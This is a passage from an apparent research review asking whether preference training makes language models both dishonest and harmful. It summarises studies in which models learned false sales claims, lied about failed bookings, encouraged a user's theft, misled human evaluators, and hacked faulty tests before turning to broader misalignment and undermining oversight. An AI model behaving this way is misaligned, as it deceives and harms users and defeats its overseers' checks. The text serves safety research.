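For a given response, $U$ is the share of the model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. As $N$ grew, selection made false agreement more common on prompts with a positive tilt and less common on prompts with a negative tilt.

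Part of this result was nearly guaranteed by the method, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and then selected the responses. The informative part is that a tilt measured on instructed responses carried over to the ordinary responses of a different model. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT starting point, but this is weaker support because its developers may have used a different reward.

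### One calculation for both failures

The two-group formula can show how the same training moves honesty and conduct in opposite directions. The rates and rewards in the example below are assumed. Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt only for false factual beliefs, not for harmful help or affirming wrongdoing.

Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, and agreement has a reward advantage of 0.5. Training at strength 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$, from 0.43 to 0.71, which raises the rate to 41%. Suppose the model also gives harmful help 10% of the time, and such help has a reward disadvantage of 1. The same training lowers the odds of harmful help from 0.11 to 0.04, which reduces the rate to 4%.

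| Behaviour | Assumed tilt | Before training | At strength 1 | At strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false belief | +0.5 | 30% | 41% | 54% |
| Affirming a user's wrongdoing | +0.5 | 40% | 52% | 64% |
| Harmful help, if raters dislike it | −1 | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Harmful help, if raters like it | +1 | 10% | 23% | 45% |

Affirming wrongdoing has the same sign as false agreement because people tend to rate it favourably too, as Cheng and colleagues found for advice about personal conflicts. The two rows for harmful help correspond to the two datasets that Movva and colleagues compared. HH raters voted against engaging with violent requests, while LMArena users voted against refusals. Training on LMArena's preferences would worsen safety as well as honesty and some moral advice, although the first three rows alone might suggest that preference training improves safety.

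With these assumed figures, doubling the strength moves every behaviour further in the same direction, though a few very high rewards could reverse this in a real model. If two failures both worsen as $\beta$ increases, each covaries positively with the reward, but unrelated features of the responses could produce the two covariances.

### How much of the change runs through agreement

The law of total covariance can separate a shared source from the rest. Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and write $w$ for $e^{\beta r}$. Then

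$$\mathrm{Cov}(g,w)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[g\mid A],\,\mathbb{E}[w\mid A]\big)}_{\text{through agreement}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(g,w\mid A)\big]}_{\text{everything else}}$$

If a share $a$ of responses agree, the first part equals $a(1-a)(g_1-g_0)(w_1-w_0)$, where the subscripts 1 and 0 mark averages among agreeing and non-agreeing responses. It is positive when agreeing responses show the failure more often and receive more reward. The second part compares responses that agree equally, so it captures rewards and penalties unrelated to agreement. Dividing each part by $Z$ converts it to a change in the failure rate.

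Suppose the user in the earlier case, who wants to paste a former supervisor's signature onto a document, believes the rules allow it. The reference model endorses this belief in 30% of its responses and helps with the forgery in 10%. It helps in 24% of the responses that endorse the belief and in 4% of the others. As in the table, training raises the overall rate of false agreement to 41% and lowers the overall rate of harmful help to 4%. Rewards now vary within each group, so the advantage of 0.5 and the disadvantage of 1 refer to the logarithm of $m_1/m_0$.

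For false agreement, $g$ and $A$ are the same variable, so the whole increase of 11.4 percentage points runs through agreement. For harmful help, the part through agreement is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.7\times(0.24-0.04)\times(1.65-1)}{1.19}\approx+0.023$$

where the reward weights are scaled so that non-agreeing responses average 1. The total change is −6.1 points, so everything else must contribute −8.4. The reward for agreement pushes both failures upwards, and a separate penalty on harm hides this in the second one. Two failures can therefore share a cause even when training moves them in opposite directions. Comparing scores before and after training, as Li and colleagues did, cannot detect a shared cause of this kind.

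Researchers could run this calculation on any open reward model by sampling responses from the SFT model, labelling each for agreement, falsehood and harm, and scoring them. The result would show how the reward varies with these labels, but not why. Agreeing responses may score higher because they are longer or friendlier, and the first part of the formula would include that effect. Rewriting a response so that only its agreement changes would be a better test.

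The choice of $A$ also matters. If a user admits fault and the model flatters them by disagreeing, a detector of agreement would count the reply as a correction. A measure of whether the reply tells users what they hope to hear would identify the flattery.

### The Marketplace experiment

Liang and colleagues found a large change of this kind in Marketplace, their simulated shop. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, compared pairs of conversations and picked the one with better service. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation in each of three settings (the shop, restaurant recommendations and course advice).

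They also calculated the customer's real gain. Buying nothing counts as 0, and buying a product without the required feature counts as −1. Buying a suitable product counts as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,456 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,010 gets 0.69. Training on immediate ratings pushed the real gain below zero.

In the follow-up study, Liang and colleagues varied only the information the assistant had about the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B generated the claim that the product had the feature the customer wanted.

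| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature is unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B changed similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was unspecified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent. A measure of how closely claims followed the facts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The models' estimated beliefs changed much less, as we would expect if training rewards the claims without changing the underlying knowledge.

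The covariance result helps explain why the assistant's knowledge made so little difference. A customer who cannot see the feature table reacts the same way to a false "yes" as to an unsupported one, so both should have about the same reward advantage. For Llama-3-8B, training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 21 when the feature was unspecified and 16 when it was absent. The multiplier was only about 6 when the product had the feature, so the explanation fits the data imperfectly, though that figure is imprecise because the rate of positive claims was close to 100%.

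Liang and colleagues then had the simulated customer buy a product and learn whether it met the requirement before giving feedback. Raters still preferred responses that satisfied them, but false promises no longer did so once they knew the outcome. Models trained on these later ratings told customers when no product was suitable, and both satisfaction and real gain rose. The researchers also found improvements in both with human participants.

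They give a theoretical reason for this. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, which the assistant's claims can influence. A simulated outcome doesn't depend on those claims as long as the simulator never sees the conversation. The simulator may still be wrong about televisions, but the assistant can't mislead it to earn a better rating.

Training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. A rater who verified every statement could still approve of such a reply. In a regression on customers' real gains, Liang and colleagues found that paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after it. The increase made it the most damaging of the four kinds of misleading rhetoric they measured.

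The false claims in Marketplace are dishonest and also harm the customer, so in one sense honesty and conduct worsened together. But the harm came from the falsehoods, and the experiment gave the assistant no chance to do wrong without lying. It also does not show whether the same reward would produce cruelty or bad moral advice.

### Learning to convince people

An earlier study tested human evaluators instead of simulated ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with PPO on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it. They earned more for correct judgments.

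People approved of the trained models' output 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, depending on the task and reward, while its correctness barely changed. They also accepted more wrong answers. When the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, people accepted 70.2% of wrong reading answers, up from 46.7%, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

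Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task was never given the passage. Their full account on ICLR Blogposts adds that the model answering the questions received an extract too short to answer 86% to 88% of them. When they repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

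Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model that reasoned step by step and saw the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it doesn't by itself explain the original decline.

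They did not repeat the human evaluation, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands for those models. It shows that a model trained on a reward computed without the passage can learn to fool people who could consult the passage. It is poor evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect when the reward model and the assistant have the information they need.

### Training on users' feedback

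*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports dishonesty and harmful advice together. Language models played the users and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs down. They trained a safety-tuned Llama-3-8B on these labels with KTO, then repeated the process over several rounds. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues, which accepts that training on user feedback can encourage manipulation and questions only the evidence about paid annotators.

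In the booking conversations, the assistant tried to reserve a ticket or a table, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go.

In the therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as drinking, theft or violence and rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained assistant called the plan clever, said it was borrowing, not stealing, and recommended keeping a close eye on the inventory. By approving that reply, the user rewarded a falsehood, an excuse for wrongdoing and help with a crime at the same time.

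Before training, the model almost never behaved this way in either setting, but the covariance formula shows how repeated training can make such behaviour common. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.1% and a reward advantage of 2, and each round of training starts from the previous round's model. At strength 1, a single round raises the probability to only 0.7%. Five rounds multiply the odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and raise the probability to 96%.

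The therapy experiments also included users who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to recognize them and treated the others properly. In one variation, the two kinds of user differed only in whether their favourite colour was red or blue, and the model learned to rely on that. Reward can therefore favour opposite responses to two people with the same problem, and an average over all users would hide the harm to a small group.

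Williams and colleagues trained models on one kind of conversation at a time. Their results therefore show that the same type of feedback can produce lies in one setting and harmful encouragement in another, but not that a single learned tendency causes both. The set-up was also artificial, since the booking tool always failed. Most of the users were simulated by a model of the same size as the assistant, and the researchers chose the settings because they expected problems there.

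### What raters reward and what they can check

These experiments suggest that how raters respond to a failure may matter more than whether it is factual or ethical. On this hypothesis, a failure becomes more common when raters like its effect or cannot see it, and less common when they notice and dislike it. Both factual and ethical failures can fall into any of these cases.

| How the rater responds to the flaw | Factual example | Ethical example | Expected effect of training |
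|---|---|---|---|
| Notices and dislikes it | An obvious error in a short sum | Help with planning a bank robbery | Less common |
| Notices but likes the response | Exaggerated praise for a user's poem | Encouragement to steal | More common |
| Misses it, and the response looks better | A false claim about a television | Advice that blames an absent friend | More common |
| Misses it, and the response looks no better | A wrong date in a footnote | A slight to a stranger in a story | Little change |

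The hypothesis explains why dishonesty and harmful compliance diverged in some experiments and rose together in others. It also fits the results Williams and colleagues got when they used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that reservations had succeeded but began steering users away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching. In Marketplace, letting the customer see the outcome meant that honest claims were rewarded instead of false ones.

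The hypothesis that failures depend on what raters reward and can check is hard to test, because it can explain almost any result after the fact. If a failure becomes more common, someone can always say that raters must have liked it or missed it. To make the hypothesis testable, researchers would have to measure how often raters notice each flaw, and how they vote when they do, before training the model. The useful cases are those where this hypothesis predicts something different from a simple split between facts and ethics, such as an obvious factual error and a subtle moral one. If failures split by facts and ethics, all the factual failures should rise or fall together. If they depend on what raters reward and can check, the obvious factual error should become rarer while the subtle moral failure becomes more common.

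The evidence also relies heavily on simulated raters. Language models supplied the training feedback in both Marketplace and the user-feedback study, and the study with human evaluators has the faults described above. Products in use provide some support. Shapira and colleagues cite reports, including OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy in GPT-4o, that such behaviour resulted from giving short-term preference signals too much weight. But a company's explanation of its own product is not a controlled comparison and doesn't separate false agreement from bad moral advice.

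Another objection is that false claims and bad moral advice harm different people. The customer who buys the wrong television because of a false sales pitch regrets it, so seeing the outcome changes the customer's rating. Someone whom an assistant has encouraged to cut off a friend may remain satisfied, because the person harmed is the friend, who does not rate the conversation. Informing raters better would correct the sales pitch but might not correct the moral advice. To correct failures of this kind, developers would need to ask the person harmed, or someone judging on that person's behalf.

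Approval during preference optimization also cannot explain failures that were already present before it began. The covariance formula describes only the change from the reference model, and the models that Yang and colleagues tested already validated most users who were at fault after SFT. Validation then fell in two model families, so any reward for comforting people who had behaved badly was too weak to raise the rate in those families.

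Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one can affect the responses to others. Rewarding false claims about televisions could change how the model advises people about their friends, even if no rater ever saw such advice. The reward tilt on the friendship prompts would not predict this change.

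## Whether one failure spreads into the other

Much of the evidence that one failure can spread into another comes from research on emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling users about the flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then responded to prompts unrelated to programming by telling people to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, and calling for the eradication of humanity.

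Researchers disagree about the reason. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to internal features that represent a toxic persona, while other researchers think the model learns the bad intent that the examples imply.

Domingues and colleagues count a behaviour after such training as emergent misalignment only if it appears on subjects other than the one trained on and does not come from lost ability. The first condition excludes a model that learns from bad medical advice and then gives more of it, because it has only learned its task. The second excludes a confused model, which may say harmful things without any change in its tendencies.

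### From bad answers to dishonesty

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on bad answers about one subject makes it lie about others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on code, mathematics or medical questions. Each dataset came in three versions, with correct answers, subtle errors or severe errors.

The researchers then measured honesty with three groups of prompts from MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own belief under pressure. On prompts that supply the relevant facts, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For correct and wrong medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. In one example, a model told a customer that a product was healthy, although its stated belief was that the product was under investigation for harmful substances. On requests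 for disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the honesty score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it.

Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, in which the model reasons before it answers. A reply counts as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with the model's belief but the final answer contradicts that belief. The original model was deceptive in 26.94% of cases. The table shows the rates after training.

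| Training subject | Correct answers | Subtle errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.67% | 31.61% | 26.79% |
| Mathematics | 24.00% | 24.29% | 31.07% |
| Medicine | 22.16% | 29.38% | 34.46% |

The largest gap is in medicine, where training on severe errors produced a deception rate of 34.46% and training on correct answers produced 22.16%. The difference is 12.3 percentage points, or 56% of the lower rate, although the paper describes it as an increase of nearly 35%. Training on correct answers also made the model less deceptive than the original, which accounts for 4.8 of the 12.3 points. The version trained on severely insecure code was no more deceptive than the original model.

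These percentages come from a small test. The medical figures match 61 deceptive replies out of 177 and 39 out of 176, so the difference between them has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Most of the other gaps in the table could be due to chance. The MASK results are stronger evidence because the drops are larger.

It is less clear which failure spread. Bad medical advice is both false and harmful, so a model could learn from it to say false things or to hurt people. Training on wrong mathematics, which is false but mostly harmless, lowered honesty on the fact-based prompts even more than training on bad medical advice did. Learning to state falsehoods may therefore be enough to produce lying, in which case much of this spread is from one honesty failure to another rather than from an ethical failure to an honesty failure.

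### How little bad data is enough

Real training sets are more likely to contain a few bad examples than to consist entirely of them. Hu and colleagues imitated this by adding bad medical answers to a general set of instructions. When they added one bad answer for every hundred ordinary examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's honesty score on the fact-based prompts fell 25% below the original model's and more than 30% below that of a version trained on the ordinary examples alone. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell only 8%. Adding 5% to 20% bad data barely changed either model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so routine capability testing would not have revealed the problem.

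Deception was less sensitive to bad data. In Qwen, the deception rate rose from 18.89% with no bad data to 22.78% with 2% and 26.26% with 20%. Llama's rate showed no steady pattern. It was 25.70% with clean data, 21.11% with 5% bad data, 30.56% with 30% and 26.70% with 50%.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on four models with 27 to 235 billion parameters. With 1% bad medical data, dishonesty in the two worst-affected models was about 30 and 24 percentage points higher than before fine-tuning. Cleaner data reduced the effect but did not remove it. Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, because the baseline was the original model. The two studies share several researchers, so the second is not an independent replication.

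### Feedback from users who want bad advice

Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the training signal was user approval. They wrote 50 scenarios for an AI therapist and had GPT-4o mini play the users, such as an office worker with a history of alcoholism who wants to start drinking again. Benign users wanted real help, while biased users wanted encouragement. After each conversation, the simulated user rated the assistant.

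The assistant was again Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained one version with SFT on the 10,000 best-rated conversations. They trained another with KTO, using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the 10,000 worst-rated as bad ones. The table shows how often the models were deceptive on DeceptionBench, which is not about therapy.

| Share of biased users | After SFT | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
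| 0% | 27.93% | 27.93% |
| 10% | 30.51% | 31.10% |
| 20% | 28.84% | 30.18% |
| 50% | 33.52% | 31.52% |
| 100% | 36.52% | 32.17% |

The top row is the proper control because it shows the effect of training on these conversations without any bias. Making 10% of users biased added only 2.6 points to that control after SFT and 3.2 after KTO, well within the margin of error for a test of this size. Even the 8.6-point rise from SFT on biased users alone is close to that margin. The two control figures also match in every category of deception, which suggests that a single run was used for both methods and that KTO therefore has no control of its own.

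Other results are similar, however. When 5% of users were biased, honesty on the fact-based MASK prompts fell from 47.81 to 44.89 under SFT and from 48.00 to 41.4 under KTO. Biased feedback also raised dishonesty in Liu and colleagues' larger models, though less under KTO than under SFT.

This experiment comes closest of these to showing that rater approval of harmful advice can lead to dishonesty elsewhere. The ethical failure may not have caused the dishonesty, because advice that encourages a relapse often contains falsehoods too, as the reply to the pharmacist did in the similar experiment by Williams and colleagues. Researchers could test this by removing conversations that contain false statements before training and checking whether deception still rises.

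### From flattery and falsehood to wider harm

Domingues and colleagues provide evidence for the opposite direction. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each fine-tuned model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using 3,202 prompts. One dataset contained about 10,000 sycophantic replies, mostly about politics and science, and another contained about 5,000 replies with invented facts.

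The researchers removed every test question whose subject appeared anywhere in the training data, so that they could distinguish failures that had spread from those the models had learned directly. For these two datasets, five behaviours still had enough questions after filtering: deception, dangerous content, abusive content, discrimination and hostility to humans. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers.

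The score for each behaviour is the rise in its rate as a share of the largest rise possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% gives a score of 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% gives 0.2, so the same increase looks larger when the behaviour was already common.

Across the five behaviours and eight models, the average score was 0.33 after sycophancy training and 0.31 after training on invented facts. Deception rose the most in most of the 13 datasets, but it cannot account for these averages alone, because no score can exceed 1. The other four behaviours must have averaged at least 0.16 after sycophancy training and 0.14 after training on invented facts. Control models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the prompts are unlikely to be the cause.

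Training a model on sycophancy or invented facts can change behaviour that has little to do with either. The standard test for emergent misalignment, eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, only partly detects this. On that test, 17% of answers counted as misaligned after sycophancy training and 8% after training on invented facts. The figure was 18% after training on incorrect financial advice, although that training caused less than half as much change across the measured behaviours.

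The deception score calls for caution. The AI judges compared each reply with a reference answer, not with the model's belief, so a sincere mistake could count as deception. Their agreement with human labels on deception was 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deception was also common before training. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, a score of 0.425 represents a rise of only 12 percentage points from a starting rate of 70%.

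Susceptibility also varied greatly between models, with average scores across all datasets ranging from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability. Qwen's near-zero score may come from the training method, which adjusted the attention layers in only a quarter of that model's unusual architecture. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

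The experiment shows that learning to flatter can make a model more abusive or more willing to give dangerous help. It does not show that learning to agree with false claims makes a model excuse its users' cruelty, because none of the eight behaviours is moral sycophancy or moral judgment.

### From reward hacking to both

Reward hacking could also cause both failures, even when the hack itself deceives and harms nobody. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks and found that the hacking generalized to misaligned behavior.

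MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit the tests also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight.

Jose and Stastny built an open version of this experiment. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. The prompt hinted at these tricks. They trained the model with GRPO, which generates several answers to each problem and learns from the differences between their rewards.

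The researchers ran the training five times and scored the resulting models on ten measures of misalignment. Eight of the measures came from conversations with an automated auditor. In another test, the model worked as an assistant at a trading firm and could gain influence by accusing a colleague of a compliance violation it had made up.

Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Training on a repaired version of the tasks, where hacking was impossible, did not raise misalignment either. Reinforcement learning on code therefore does not cause misalignment unless the model learns to hack.

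This design cannot show whether honesty and ethics fail separately, because the main score averages all ten measures. Framing a colleague, for example, involves both lying and harming someone, so a model might do it because it has become more dishonest, more callous or both. Scoring false statements and harmful acts separately in the same scenarios would help tell these apart.

### What inoculation says about the cause

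Developers can often stop one failure from spreading into the other by changing only the instructions used during training. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable or expected, then remove that instruction when they evaluate it. Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests, and added, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment score was close to that of models that had never learned to.

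The reward and the hacks were the same with and without the instruction, so the instruction should not have made such a difference if the reward had directly favoured dishonesty or harm. The result suggests that the failures spread through what the model associates with hacking. Learning to hack against the developer's wishes moves the model towards other unwanted behaviour, but the model associates hacking less with such behaviour when the developer permits it.

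*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers a related explanation for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data that normally causes emergent misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but the broader misalignment was much weaker. The researchers suggest that the added line accounts for the malice in the examples, so the model can fit them without becoming more malicious in general.

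The mathematics of training makes this plausible. In a simplified case with only two possible responses, training on a response that the model already gives with probability $p$ pushes the model towards that response with a strength proportional to $1-p$, so the push is weaker when the response is already likely. Suppose a model writes insecure code 1% of the time normally and 90% of the time when told to be malicious. If it is trained on insecure code, the push starts at 0.99 without the instruction and at 0.1 with it.

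Teaching models beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable did not reduce their misalignment once they learned to hack. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. These models then spoke favourably of hacking and defended that view in debate. But after they learned to hack, their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it.

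They had more success creating a new association. When the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, models that later learned to hack adopted those stances. This is direct evidence that learning one behaviour can lead a model to adopt another because of what it has read about the first, even without a reward common to both.

Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested. Inoculation can also confine a problem to certain prompts without removing it. *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) examined training that led models to identify as Hitler. After inoculation, none did so without a system prompt, but 90% did when given the inoculation prompt again. Without a system prompt, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models without inoculation,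 but some other prompts raised the inoculated models' rate to 13%.

The boundary that a model learns can also be crude. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked bad behaviour with an invented word and found that prompts containing the word brought the behaviour back. Prompts that negated the original instruction often did so too. These results show that the training context affects where the behaviour appears later, but the claim that inoculation removes the cause is too strong.

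### Similarity between the training data and the test

A failure spreads more strongly to situations that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 Chatbot Arena prompts were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activations, then scored how evil the fine-tuned model's replies were. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to draw more evil replies, with an average correlation between distance and evilness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses the best-performing layer of each model, but the pattern held across many layers.

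Format mattered as well as subject. When the researchers wrote the same content as code instead of conversational advice, misalignment dropped by an average of 52.5%. Conversational advice is closer than code to the questions researchers usually ask afterwards.

These findings suggest that false product claims would spread more readily into other conversations where a user hopes for a particular answer than into judgments about a story, for example. Researchers could test this by measuring, before training, the distance between the sales conversations and each kind of moral prompt. If the distance predicted which moral failures appeared, the spread would look more like ordinary generalization than a change of character.

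Training on harmless data can also produce some misalignment. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 5.88% of coherent replies after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and in 4.52% after training on scatological ones. An earlier study found 4.01% after training on malicious code. At rates this low, a bad answer does not prove that the model has learned malice from its data.

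The length of the training responses can also affect the results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, but largely because the responses differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and then aligned again repeatedly. Experiments on honesty and ethics should therefore match the good and bad training responses for length and format.

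### How far the results carry over to preference training

Most of this evidence comes from SFT on deliberately bad examples or from rewards for passing tests. SFT can teach a model a response it would almost never have given, but PPO can reinforce only what the model generates during training, so PPO gives a well-behaved model some protection.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied this protection in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on simulated user approval, using GRPO, which, like PPO, learns from the model's own responses. Half of the users rewarded answers that served a short-sighted wish, and half wanted sound advice. In one conversation, a 23-year-old aspiring model asked about smoking to stay thin, and the assistant replied that they would "be a fool not to try".

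Larger models behaved better in some environments but not in others. The researchers measured how much more harmful the assistant became towards the short-sighted users than towards the others. The table shows how this gap correlated with model size.

| Environment | How the model could please short-sighted users | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encourage an existing problem, such as substance abuse | −0.84 |
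| General chatbot | Encourage a harmful act the user had not tried before | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Take the user's side | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapists but more harmful in the other two settings. Telling the general chatbot that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation between size and harm. Also stating the user's vulnerabilities and removing differences in writing style brought the result close to that of the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing from a user's tone that the user wants approval.

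The protection in the therapy setting came from earlier safety training, not from size alone. Two base models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. However, a chat model with 4 billion parameters resisted only for the first half of training, then became more harmful than two smaller ones.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found a possible link between the two failures. Models that agreed more with users' opinions before training learned more harmful encouragement in the general-chatbot setting, with a correlation of 0.87. General capability predicted the harm slightly better, at 0.90, so sycophancy may only have been a sign of capability. In the therapy setting, sycophancy did not predict harm. The researchers tested each model in the environment where they had trained it, so their results concern how harmful behaviour starts rather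 than how it spreads.

DPO and KTO offer less of this protection when the training responses come from a source other than the model being trained, because those responses can include things the model would rarely say. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO can pass on sycophancy from the models that wrote the training responses, even when the data looks neutral. Some references to sycophancy remained in the data, so the model may have learned some of the behavior directly from them. The failure still spread between models under real preference training, but this does not show that an honesty failure can spread into an ethical one.

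Preference data may also contain cues that limit how far a failure spreads. If a user's message shows that they want reassurance, the model can learn to reassure people who ask for it without becoming less honest with everyone else. The assistants that Williams and colleagues trained behaved this way, encouraging harm only for the users who rewarded it. Failures should then spread less across users in general, but strongly to new users who give similar cues. This is a conjecture, and it is compatible with the small effects that Hu and colleagues found with biased users.

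A direct test would use the sales comparisons from the earlier example, with no moral advice in them. Researchers would run DPO once with ordinary prompts and once with a prompt saying that the assistant is demonstrating dishonest sales techniques. They would also need a control trained to prefer honest answers to the same customers. If the model's moral advice worsened only in the ordinary run, the failure would have spread through what the model associates with deceiving customers. If it worsened equally in both runs, a more direct connection would be more likely, such as a general habit of telling people what they hope to hear.

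There is little evidence that either failure spreads strongly enough during ordinary training to make both rise or fall together. In the model families that Yang and colleagues followed, validation of users at fault rose during SFT while factual sycophancy fell. If learning to validate users at fault had strongly increased factual sycophancy, both should have risen, unless the many correct answers in the same training data kept factual sycophancy low.

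## Whether dishonest and harmful outputs use the same internal parts

Tests of behaviour can show that two failures become more common together, but not that the model produces them in the same way. An assistant that lies about a television and also helps with a forgery may use one internal component for both, or two largely separate ones. To find out, researchers change a small part of a model and measure which behaviours change.

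### What the methods can show

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A behaviour often corresponds to a direction in this space. The simplest way to find the direction is to average the activations $h$ over responses that show the behaviour and over responses that don't, then subtract:

$$w=\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-},\qquad h'=h+\alpha w$$

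The second formula describes steering. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A direction that separates the two groups of responses shows only that the activations contain information about the behaviour. Steering tests whether the direction also affects what the model writes. Other methods act on attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones), features learned by a sparse autoencoder, or single weights.

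| Method | What researchers change | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activations, along one direction | The direction can influence the behaviour | A large push can damage the model |
| Attention-head ablation | The output of one head, which they switch off | The model normally relies on that head | One head can do several jobs |
| Sparse autoencoder | The strength of one learned feature | A feature that people can describe influences the behaviour | The description may be wrong |
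| Weight pruning | Selected weights, which they set to zero | The behaviour depends on those weights | The same weights may serve other tasks |

None of these methods shows how a component came to do what it does. Preference training may use a component that formed during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for "evil" and "sycophantic" directions at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3. They found usable directions within the first 0.22% of training. These early directions also steered the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. A component that contributes to both dishonesty and harm could therefore be left over from pretraining, regardless of what raters later rewarded.

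Steering with either direction had less effect after DPO than after SFT, but this does not necessarily mean that DPO suppressed both traits. Yang and colleagues found that DPO made OLMo 3 more likely to validate users who were at fault, and a model that already flatters more has less room to respond to a push towards flattery.

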